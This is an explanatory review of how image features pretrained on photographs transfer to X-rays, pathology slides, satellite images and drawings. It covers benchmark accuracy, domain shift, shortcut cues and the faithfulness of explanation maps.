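# Using image features learned from photographs on other kinds of image: accuracy and the quality of explanations

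## What are pretrained image features, and what makes an image domain non-natural?

In computer vision, transfer learning means training a neural network on one collection of images and then reusing it for a different task. The first collection is usually ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labeled training photographs of everyday things in 1,000 classes. The new task often has far fewer images that look quite different, such as chest X-rays, microscope slides, satellite images, or small gray pictures of shoes and shirts. The reused part of the network, called the backbone, is everything except the final classifier. It turns each image into a list of numbers, which are the pretrained features.

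*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) described the practice as the de facto method for deep learning on medical images, with uses from reading chest X-rays to judging the quality of human embryos for IVF. People who use such a classifier want correct answers, and in a hospital they often also want to know what an answer is based on. Features learned from photographs might be good enough to produce correct answers but not to explain them well.

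### From pixels to a feature vector

A color photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A convolutional network applies filters, which are small squares of weights, to this grid. Each filter slides over the image and at every position outputs a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, so a given pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map, and the next layer's filters slide over these feature maps.

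*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is a widely used example. It takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time, producing maps of 112 × 112. Later stages reduce the maps to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side, while the number of maps grows to 2,048. The network then averages each map over its 49 positions to produce a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. A final layer converts this vector into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and transfer learning discards that layer.

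The averaging step, called global average pooling, comes from *Network In Network* (2013), which recommended it partly because summing out spatial information makes the network less sensitive to where an object sits. This suits a photograph of a dog better than an image of a tiny lesion, because a response confined to one of the 49 positions enters the average at a forty-ninth of its strength.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), an image of height H and width W with patches of P × P pixels yields N = HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches. The model flattens each patch into a vector, maps it linearly to a fixed length (768 in the Base version) and adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. It also puts one extra vector,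 the class token, at the front of the sequence. The sequence then passes through twelve layers of self-attention, where each vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others. The feature vector is the 768 numbers at the class token's position after the last layer.

Convolution has built-in assumptions that neighboring pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. A vision transformer must learn most of this from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularization, scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, and that the gap disappeared with 14 to 300 million training images.

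### What the backbone learned from

The same architecture can learn quite different features depending on its training task. In supervised pretraining, the task is to predict labels that people assigned, so the features have to separate the ImageNet classes but don't need to preserve anything else about the image.

Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. Contrastive methods make altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping or recoloring it, and train the network to give copies of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Masked-image methods hide parts of the picture and train the network to fill them in. The largest recent effort of this kind, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), includes a backbone with seven billion parameters, built to serve many tasks with its weights unchanged.

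Image-text pretraining learns image features from images paired with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text, and training moves the encodings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Siméoni and colleagues class this as weak supervision because the text already accompanies the image, so no annotator has to write it.

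### Four ways to build the new classifier

Write f(x) for the feature vector that the backbone computes for image x, and suppose the new task has K classes.

A **linear probe** keeps the backbone frozen and trains only a linear classifier on top, with scores Wf(x) + b. This takes little compute because the classifier has few parameters. For the five grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, a linear probe on ResNet-50 features has 5 × 2,048 weights and 5 offsets, or 10,245 parameters, while Raghu and colleagues count 23,570,408 in their whole ResNet-50. *DWFF-Net* (2025), a farmland-mapping system with a larger trained component on top of a frozen DINOv3 backbone, gives the usual reasons for freezing: faster training, less memory, and less risk of overfitting a small dataset. However, a probe can only reweight the features the backbone already computes, so if those features drop the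 difference between two tissues, no choice of W can recover it.

**Partial fine-tuning** trains only some of the weights, often those in the later layers. Another version inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, into a frozen backbone. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) recommends parameter-efficient methods of this general kind for specialized medical domains where linear probing leaves a gap in performance.

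**Full fine-tuning** continues training every weight from its pretrained value. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, remove the old classifier, attach a new layer of D × K weights initially set to zero (D is the length of the feature vector), and train the whole network on the new images.

**Training from scratch** uses the same architecture but starts from random weights. It mostly serves as a control. A fine-tuned network may do well because it was pretrained on photographs or just because of its architecture, and telling which requires a comparison with a network that was not pretrained on photographs. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compares fixed features, full fine-tuning and training from scratch for 16 networks on 12 datasets.

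A claim such as "ImageNet features work on X-rays" is incomplete unless we know how the features were used. After full fine-tuning, they are no longer purely features of photographs. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) also report, in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, that evaluation with a linear classifier gave poorer transfer than fine-tuning and led to different conclusions.

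### Domain shift

A domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. With x for the image and y for the label, one can write the joint distribution in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

A shift means that p(x, y) differs between training and use, and the standard types differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes while the distribution of labels for a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a tumor-outlining model trained on brain scans of mostly older patients. Younger patients' brains differ in size and appearance, but an expert would outline the tumor in any given scan the same way.

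Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed, so the same kinds of case appear in different proportions. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

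In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same image would get a different label in the other place. The hospital data also contain concept shift, because the software that labeled Mount Sinai's images counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. The gap between pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore reflect both sicker patients and a looser definition. Zech and colleagues could not fully separate these causes, and real shifts tend to be mixed in this way.

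Differences between scanners are hard to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats them as covariate shift, while Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category, acquisition shift, because the same anatomy produces different pixels. If a weaker scanner blurs small lesions away, a clean-looking image becomes less reliable evidence of health, so p(y|x) changes along with p(x).

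Transfer from photographs involves two separate gaps. The first is between the photographs and the new kind of image, for example between ImageNet and a set of X-rays. The two datasets share no labels, so only their image distributions, p(x), can be compared. The second is between the X-rays used to train a classifier and those from another hospital, where all the types of shift above can occur. Researchers call both gaps "domain shift", but a backbone that works well on X-rays may still produce a classifier that fails on another hospital's images.

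### What sets other images apart

In VTAB, a benchmark of 19 tasks, Zhai and colleagues call images *natural* if they come from standard cameras and *specialized* if they come from satellites, aerial photography, microscopes or medical devices. A third group, *structured*, tests counting, distance and position, mostly on simulated scenes. Sorting images by equipment is useful but imprecise, because the natural group includes close-ups of textures and cropped house numbers, neither of which looks much like a typical ImageNet picture. It is probably better to consider several separate properties that an image may have or lack.

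A photograph has three color channels (red, green and blue), an X-ray has one, and satellite sensors often record additional bands. A backbone trained on photographs has no input for the extra bands, so users drop them or alter the first layer. Dropping them can still work well. *DINO Soars* (2026) notes that DINOv3, restricted to the three color channels, outperformed established models for satellite data that use every band.

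Stained tissue, radar speckle and bone differ from photographs in their distributions of brightness, contrast and fine detail. When Siméoni and colleagues pretrained a version of DINOv3 on satellite images, they reset the color averages used for normalization. A microscope slide also has no upright position, whereas a dog in a photograph is nearly always upright.

Image resolution varies widely across the datasets in *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026), a benchmark on images of the retina. One dataset has images of 304 × 304 pixels, while others have images of 4288 × 2848 and 4000 × 4000. Some of the datasets are tiny, and the smallest has 15 images.

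ImageNet photographs often have one clear subject, whereas the target in a medical image can be small or diffuse. Raghu and colleagues point out that a medical image usually shows a whole region of the body, and that the diagnosis depends on local variations in texture, such as red dots in the retina that indicate diabetic retinopathy or white, opaque patches in a lung that indicate pneumonia. Every image in the dataset shows the same body part, so recognizing the eye or the chest doesn't help with the diagnosis.

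### One small picture on its way into the network

Preprocessing has to bridge these differences before the network can compute any features. For example, grayscale images of 28 × 28 pixels are common in teaching datasets. ResNet-50 halves the grid five times, so an image of that size would shrink to a single position by the last stage. The usual remedy has three steps.

1. Enlarge the picture to 224 × 224. It now has 50,176 pixels where it had 784, which is 64 times as many. Every new pixel is a copy or a weighted average of old ones, so the enlargement adds no information.
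2. Copy the single gray channel three times, to fill the places of red, green and blue. The network receives 150,528 numbers, all of them computed from the original 784.
3. Normalize with ImageNet statistics: subtract the mean of each channel over ImageNet and divide by its standard deviation. For intensities between 0 and 1 the customary means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225.

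After the third step, the three copies differ. A mid-gray pixel of 0.5 becomes about 0.07 in red, 0.20 in green and 0.42 in blue. The average ImageNet pixel is slightly warm in tone, so neutral gray comes out faintly blue relative to it.

After enlargement, each original pixel fills an 8 × 8 block, which is bigger than the 7 × 7 filters in the first layer of ResNet-50. Those filters were trained on the fine detail of photographs, but here they are applied to flat areas and gradual transitions. In a vision transformer, a 16 × 16 patch covers only 2 × 2 original pixels.

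Large images, by contrast, lose detail when they are shrunk. Reducing a retinal photograph from 4288 × 2848 pixels to 224 × 224 merges about 243 pixels into each remaining one, so a red dot ten pixels wide becomes smaller than a single pixel. Zech and colleagues, who shrank their X-rays to 224 × 224 as most people in the field do, warned that this loses valuable findings and may lead a model to rely on other cues.

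### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

There are three main kinds of explanation for image classifiers. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the prediction, and software usually draws it as a colored overlay. A concept explanation describes the prediction in terms of properties, such as "striped". A prototype explanation presents stored example images, or parts of them, that the new image resembles. All three can use the backbone's features, so features that suit a domain poorly can harm both the prediction and the explanation.

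For example, suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. The token looks different at each of two hospitals, and one hospital has many more pneumonia cases than the other. The token is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the property of interest. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists real shortcuts, including pen marks next to skin lesions and chest drains in patients being treated for a collapsed lung. The pneumonia classifier would do well on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. If an attribution map highlighted only the token, a doctor would find the map absurd, since pneumonia is in the lungs, but the map would correctly show what the classifier relies on.

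The usual terms for this come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg on language models. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if it convinces people. The map of the token is faithful but implausible. With the same classifier, and so the same accuracy, a map that highlighted the patient's lungs would be plausible but unfaithful. It would do more harm, because the doctor would have no reason to look again.

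Zech and colleagues report a similar case. They trained a pneumonia model on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). The model reached 0.931 on new images from the two sites together and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, though the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases. But the same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital, without looking at them, gave 0.861, so much of the 0.931 could come from telling the hospitals apart.

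The metal token is also real, but it appeared in the heat maps of a separate network trained to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images. Nobody showed that the pneumonia model used the token. The model would not have needed the token to identify the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. A heat map that highlighted only the token would quite possibly be an incomplete explanation.

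Researchers can check accuracy against labels and ask people about plausibility, but they have nothing comparable to check faithfulness against, because no one can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, in which different indirect tests rest on different assumptions and may measure different things. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) is stricter, advising researchers not to claim faithfulness until the problem is solved, and not to use plausibility as the only measure either.

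## How accurate are photograph-trained features on other kinds of image?

Features learned from photographs are accurate enough on most other images to be worth trying, but how much they improve accuracy varies widely. On a large set of retinal photographs, starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised the AUROC of a ResNet-50 by 0.003. On slides of lymph-node tissue, frozen ImageNet features reached 0.842, while features learned from pathology images reached 0.965. Most studies compare a photograph-trained network only with one that started from random weights or only with one pretrained on the kind of image the task uses. The same network may look good in the first comparison and poor in the second.

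### ImageNet accuracy as a predictor

In the 2010s, researchers mostly ranked networks by their ImageNet accuracy and assumed the ranking would hold on other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues tested this assumption with 16 convolutional networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. Their 12 target datasets each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images, of subjects such as food, pets, aircraft and textures. One percentage point is a bigger difference at 99% accuracy than at 50%, so they converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before averaging over datasets.

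ImageNet accuracy correlated with transfer accuracy at r = 0.99 for linear probes and r = 0.96 for full fine-tuning. When the same architectures were trained from scratch, the correlation was only 0.55. Fine-tuning beat the linear probe in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, and beat training from scratch in 189. Fine-tuned networks came close to their best result after an average of 26 passes through the training data, compared with 444 for networks trained from scratch.

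Kornblith and colleagues got the 0.99 correlation after retraining all the networks on ImageNet with the same settings. With the versions that people download, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. The cause was regularization, such as label smoothing (which makes the training labels less absolute) and dropout (which switches off random units during training). These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on frozen features was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference. So two backbones with the same ImageNet score can perform very differently as frozen feature extractors.

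All 12 datasets consist of ordinary photographs, so these correlations can't tell us much about X-rays.

### Retinas and chest X-rays in 2019

A year later, Raghu and colleagues ran the comparison on two medical tasks and found that ImageNet pretraining hardly mattered. One task was to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral, using retinal photographs of 587 × 587 pixels. The other was to diagnose five conditions from chest X-rays in CheXpert, a public dataset. Each task had around 200,000 images. The researchers used the standard networks ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, along with a family of much smaller convolutional networks called CBR. They trained every network both from random weights and from ImageNet weights, with full fine-tuning, and repeated each run three times.

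These are the AUROC scores on the retinal task, for the networks that they also trained on a subset of only 5,000 images:

| Network | Parameters | Random start, all images | ImageNet start, all images | Random start, 5,000 images | ImageNet start, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
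| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.937 |

ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of performance on the retinal images. The smallest network, CBR-Tiny, has about a twentieth of ResNet-50's parameters. Its top five guesses on ImageNet included the right class 73.5% of the time, against 92% for ResNet-50, yet it scored 0.958 on the retinal images.

The chest X-ray results were mixed. With ImageNet weights, ResNet-50 gained 0.002 on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and 0.006 on edema, and lost between 0.003 and 0.011 on the other three conditions. Repeated runs often differed by more than these amounts. However, all four small networks did better on edema with pretraining, and CBR-Tiny went from 0.849 to 0.898.

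With 5,000 images, pretraining gave ResNet-50 a gain of 0.024 and the small networks almost nothing. Raghu and colleagues attribute the benefit largely to architecture, because a network built for a million images does badly on a few thousand unless something compensates. That seems to be the right explanation of the gain. But the pretrained ResNet-50 was the best model in this test, by 0.007, so someone with a small retinal dataset still had a reason to download ImageNet weights.

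Every performance figure comes from a fully fine-tuned network, so the experiment doesn't show how well frozen photograph features perform without fine-tuning. It also didn't include a network pretrained on medical images for comparison.

### Chest X-rays with current backbones

Recent benchmarks mostly compare pretrained backbones with each other and leave out networks trained from random weights. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues report the largest such benchmark on chest X-rays, with 816,183 images in seven datasets. They compared three sets of starting weights, all learned from photographs or general web images: supervised ImageNet weights, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. They fine-tuned two mid-sized networks, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B).

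The newer pretraining helped slightly. For ConvNeXt-B on 512 × 512 pixel images, switching from ImageNet to DINOv3 weights improved the AUROC on all six adult datasets by 0.001 to 0.009, including a rise from 0.815 to 0.823 on ChestX-ray14. At the usual 224 × 224 pixels, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2. The larger images helped most with small lesions and findings that depend on a sharp boundary, and made little difference for large structures such as an enlarged heart. Training on 1024 × 1024 images took several times as long and brought a significant gain in only 2 of 15 comparisons.

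Freezing the backbone made a much bigger difference. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained a lightweight classifier on frozen features from the full seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. At 224 × 224 pixels, it scored about 0.04 below the best fine-tuned network on most of the datasets and 0.074 below on the worst. At 512 × 512, the gap was still mostly 0.03 to 0.05. On ChestX-ray14 at the lower resolution, the frozen model scored 0.761, while a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with 86 million parameters and ImageNet weights scored 0.790. LoRA, a partial fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, scored between 0.013 and 0.051 lower than full fine-tuning.

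These networks also performed nearly as well on X-rays from other hospitals. After fine-tuning on MIMIC-CXR, an American hospital dataset, their scores fell by 0.009 to 0.027 on two other datasets at 512 × 512 pixels, and DINOv3 still scored higher than the older weights.

*Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* compares DINOv3 with models pretrained on medical images, using frozen backbones and linear probes. For X-rays, the medical model is BiomedCLIP, an image-text model trained on about 15 million figures and captions from research articles. The large version of DINOv3 was slightly better on ChestX-ray14 (0.787 against 0.777) and slightly worse at detecting pneumonia in a second dataset (0.871 against 0.883). On three-dimensional CT scans of the chest, DINOv3 features computed slice by slice scored 0.798, well above the 0.731 of CT-CLIP, a model built for such scans. However,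 CT-CLIP was pretrained on only about 50,000 examples, so its lower score may be due more to the amount of data than to the kind.

*Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* (2026) used linear probes to compare encoders on four diagnostic tasks, two on knee injuries, one on the breast and one on the thyroid. The encoders included two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images. The RadImageNet version beat the ImageNet version and ranked first overall. The two networks are the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them.

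Medical pretraining also seems to help when the hospital changes. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a reliability benchmark for medical image encoders, tested classifiers transferred from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. Encoders with medical pretraining averaged an AUROC of 0.717, while general-purpose ones averaged 0.540, barely better than guessing. One medical encoder, LLaVA-Med, scored only 0.504. The general-purpose result is hard to reconcile with the small losses that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured for photograph-trained networks between hospitals. Full fine-tuning could explain much of the difference, but the models, labels and direction of transfer also differ.

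### Microscope slides and the clearest failures

In classification, photograph features fall furthest behind on pathology images. A whole-slide image is far too large for a backbone, so *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* cut each slide into squares of 224 × 224 pixels, computed frozen features for each square, and trained a small module to weigh the squares and combine them into one prediction. The task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes in the 399 slides of the Camelyon16 dataset.

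UNI and CONCH, two backbones pretrained on pathology images, reached AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.961. The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 0.842, and DINOv3 did about as well. The DINOv3 family derives from 1.7 billion images, more than a thousand times as many as ImageNet has, but the extra photographs made no visible difference to this task. On slides from hospitals the classifiers had not seen, UNI and CONCH both scored 0.932 and ResNet-50 scored 0.852, so the pathology backbones kept most of their lead.

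The same benchmark included two worse failures, both in segmentation, where a model must outline structures pixel by pixel. On electron-microscope images of brain tissue, DINOv3's errors in tracing neurons were about ten times those of older, purpose-built methods. On PET scans, which show metabolic activity, it was far behind established models at outlining tumors. The proposed explanation is that photograph features are too coarse for the fine boundaries between neurons, and that they follow anatomical shape when the tumor shows up only as activity. This is plausible, but it is based on example outputs, and nobody tested it directly. The backbone was also frozen in both cases, so these results don't show how well a fine-tuned model would do.

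### Satellite images

Satellite images offer the best-controlled evidence, because several groups have trained the same kind of model once on photographs or web images and once on images taken from above. Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026) assembled five such pairs in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*. The two backbones in each pair share an architecture and a training method and differ mainly in their pretraining images. The researchers froze every backbone, used the preprocessing each was pretrained with, and trained linear probes on 10% of the labels in five datasets of aerial and satellite scenes.

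Satellite pretraining raised accuracy for three of the pairs and lowered it for two. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on two of the datasets. EuroSAT has 10 types of land cover at 10 meters per pixel, and RESISC45 has 45 types of scene, many at much finer resolution.

| General backbone | Satellite counterpart | EuroSAT, general | EuroSAT, satellite | RESISC45, general | RESISC45, satellite |
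|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | SatDINO | 96.2% | 96.4% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| CLIP | RemoteCLIP | 93.5% | 94.9% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| MAE | Scale-MAE | 94.9% | 95.7% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| MAE | SatMAE | 94.9% | 93.7% | 84.3% | 77.8% |
| DINOv3 | DINOv3-SAT | 95.9% | 94.3% | 92.1% | 79.7% |

The two MAE rows are the most informative. MAE is a masked-image method, and its two satellite versions, SatMAE and Scale-MAE, learned from the same collection of satellite images. Scale-MAE, which also accounts for how much ground a pixel covers, did better than the original MAE on most tests, while SatMAE did worse. So the domain of the pretraining images can't determine the result, at least for these models.

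Satellite-trained models sometimes scored far below photograph-trained ones. On UC Merced, a set of aerial images of places like tennis courts and storage tanks, DINOv3-SAT scored 22.5 percentage points lower than the web-trained DINOv3. On RESISC45, a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and ordinary ImageNet training scored 77.7%, about the same as SatMAE, which has 303 million parameters. Across the datasets, the paired models differed most on small man-made objects.

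DINOv3's developers, Siméoni and colleagues, found a smaller gap between the web-trained and satellite-trained models. They tested frozen seven-billion-parameter versions on six classification tasks from GEO-Bench, a satellite benchmark. The web-trained model averaged 81.6, against 81.1 for the satellite-trained one, and scored higher on five of the six tasks. Agrawal and colleagues used few labels and smaller models distilled from the large ones (trained to imitate them). Either difference could explain their much wider gap. Both studies support using the web-trained DINOv3 as the default for color images.

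Both also gave these backbones only the red, green and blue channels. This may be unfair to satellite pretraining, because using additional bands is one reason to want a specialized model. The method used to classify frozen features can also change which model is more accurate. On one dataset, SatMAE was 2.6 points worse than MAE with a linear probe but 9.3 points better with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images.

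### Drawings and handwritten digits

Some evidence about drawings comes from research on domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from labeled images in one style and must then label images in another. Zhang and Davison (2020), in *Impact of ImageNet Model Selection on Domain Adaptation*, extracted frozen features from 16 ImageNet networks and passed them to 12 different classifiers and adaptation methods. One of their three datasets, Office-Home, has 65 kinds of object in four styles: artistic depictions, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Average accuracy on Office-Home was below 70%, compared with over 85% on the two datasets that contain only photographs. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet still tended to do better on Office-Home, but the correlation was weaker. The Office-Home average includes transfer between product pictures and ordinary photographs,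 so accuracy on transfer to and from drawings is probably lower than the average.

CLIP's best-known failure is on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that has been easy to classify for decades. The original CLIP paper reports 88% accuracy, which is lower than that of logistic regression on the raw pixels. The paper attributes this to CLIP's training images, almost none of which looked like MNIST.

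But the 88% is a zero-shot result. CLIP compared each image with short descriptions of the ten digits and chose the closest, without using any labeled examples. This tests whether the image features match the right words. A linear probe only needs the features to separate the ten digits, which is an easier requirement, so the 88% does not show that CLIP's features lack the information needed to tell the digits apart. The medical and satellite benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 do not test whether later image-text models have closed the zero-shot gap.

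### Is it a matter of distance from photographs?

Accuracy falls only roughly in line with how much images differ from photographs. Frozen DINOv3 did badly on electron microscopy and PET, which are about as far from photography as medical images get. But it was level with BiomedCLIP on chest X-rays, which are gray and contain no everyday objects, and it lost clearly on pathology slides, which are in full color.

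Part of the reason may be the choice of models compared with DINOv3. UNI and CONCH specialize in pathology, whereas BiomedCLIP learned from whatever figures appeared in medical articles. A stronger X-ray specialist might have beaten DINOv3 by as much as UNI and CONCH did. The gap between two backbones depends on both of them, so it doesn't measure how far a domain is from photographs.

Color alone is also an unreliable guide. Zhao, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Transfer Learning against Self-supervised Learning*, found that supervised pretraining did better on two sets of color medical images and self-supervised pretraining did better on two grayscale sets. But they used a different network for each method (Xception for supervised and ResNet for self-supervised), and that difference alone could have produced the pattern.

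The labels matter too, and they can differ greatly from ImageNet's even when the images are similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that fine-tuning from ImageNet gave almost no benefit on two datasets of ordinary photographs. On Stanford Cars, their best network reached 93.3% with pretraining and 92.7% from scratch. On a set of aircraft photographs, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than Stanford Cars, 12,455 against 8,144, but it sorts them into 10 broad classes, while Stanford Cars has 196, by make, model and year. Telling a sports car from other kinds of car requires learning little of what distinguishes one model year from the next.

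### How many labeled images there are

Pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. Kornblith and colleagues retrained on subsets of their datasets and found that with 47 to 800 images in total, a linear probe on frozen features matched or beat fine-tuning. With more images, fine-tuning did better. On the aircraft dataset, training from scratch caught up with fine-tuning at 1,600 images, or 16 per class. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on retinal images, the gain from pretraining shrank from 0.024 with 5,000 images to 0.003 with the full dataset.

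This may explain why fine-tuning outperformed frozen DINOv3 features on chest X-rays. Most of the datasets in that study had tens of thousands of training images or more, and fine-tuning would be expected to win with that much data. The result does not show that a hospital with 200 labeled scans should fine-tune.

In the study's one small dataset, though, which had 7,728 training X-rays of children, the choice of pretraining made no measurable difference. At 512 × 512 pixels, all five fine-tuned configurations scored within 0.005 of one another. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that this dataset also has only three labels and different diseases, so its size may not be the reason.

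Wrong labels can matter as much as missing ones. The same researchers deliberately corrupted a growing share of the labels in a Vietnamese dataset of 15,000 training X-rays. With clean labels, DINOv3 scored 0.903, compared with 0.864 for ImageNet weights. When 40% of the labels were wrong, DINOv3 fell behind, scoring 0.779 compared with 0.807 for ImageNet weights.

In the satellite experiments, matched backbones differed most with only 1% to 5% of the labels. Agrawal and colleagues advise testing every candidate on the target images before choosing one, which is sensible but awkward to do with so few labels. One percent of UC Merced is 21 images, one for each class, and any used to compare backbones can't be used for training.

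## Which parts of a pretrained network carry over, and which do not?

Fine-tuning a photograph-trained network on medical images changes its early layers least and its late layers most. It is less clear that the early layers account for the improvement in accuracy. Some of that improvement comes from the numerical scale of the pretrained weights, which can be reused without any of the patterns learned from photographs.

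### From edges to object categories

Each filter in the first layer of ResNet-50 covers 7 × 7 pixels, too small to hold much more than an edge, a stripe or a patch of color. After training on ImageNet, many of these filters resemble Gabor filters, which are striped patterns with one orientation and one stripe width that fade out toward the sides. A Gabor filter responds strongly to an edge at its own angle. Ribs in X-rays and field boundaries in satellite images have edges too, so these filters respond to parts of almost any image.

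Middle layers combine the outputs of early layers over larger areas of the image. In a network trained on photographs, they detect textures, such as fur or mesh, and parts, such as eyes or wheels. Late layers combine these into evidence for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some of the textures roughly resemble textures in tissue, but a feature that separates two breeds of terrier has no obvious use on a lung scan.

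The late layers may even be unnecessary. *HistoTransfer* (2021) reports that Ke and colleagues removed the final blocks from ImageNet-pretrained networks and found no statistically significant drop in performance on chest X-rays.

### Measuring the similarity of two layers

To see which layers fine-tuning leaves largely unchanged, researchers need to compare each layer before and after. Comparing the weights directly can mislead, because two networks may compute the same features in a different order. Researchers often use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead, which compares the outputs of two layers on the same images.

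Let X be a table of outputs from one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each channel, and let Y be the matching table for the other layer. CCA looks for weights a₁ and b₁ that make the combinations Xa₁ and Yb₁ correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for another pair, uncorrelated with the combinations already found, and continues until it has p pairs, where p is the number of columns in the narrower table. The similarity of the layers is the average correlation:

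ρ = (1/p) Σᵢ corr(Xaᵢ, Ybᵢ)

Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, compared features using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), with each position in a feature map as a separate row and each channel as a column. They sampled 64 channels and about 20,000 rows at a time, and averaged the results over five such samples. There have to be many more rows than columns, because with few rows CCA can find strong correlations by chance.

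If the two tables have the same number of columns, a value of 1 means that each layer's features are linear combinations of the other's, but not that the features are useful for diagnosis. Zero is the wrong baseline, because even networks with random weights produce correlated outputs when they receive the same images. A low value shows that the features differ, but two networks with low similarity can still give the same answers, because a classifier may depend on only a few features.

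### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Raghu and colleagues used CCA to compare each layer before and after training on a medical task. The lowest layers changed least, especially in ResNet-50. But this was also true when ResNet-50 started from random weights, which contain no learned features to reuse. A large network can apparently solve the task without changing its early weights much. Better evidence of reuse is how much more similar layers stayed to their starting state when they began with pretrained rather than random weights. This difference was clear only in the lowest two stages.

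They also compared pairs of fully trained ResNet-50s. In one pair, both networks started from the same ImageNet weights, and in the other, each network started from its own random weights.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Similarity, same ImageNet start | Similarity, different random starts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.865 | 0.647 | 0.218 |
| Block 1 | 0.559 | 0.369 | 0.191 |
| Block 2 | 0.421 | 0.277 | 0.144 |
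| Block 3 | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.086 |
| Block 4 | 0.313 | 0.276 | 0.037 |

The networks' starting weights make little difference by the last block. The large differences near the input are harder to interpret, because two networks that start from identical weights and change little during training will end up similar whether or not those weights help.

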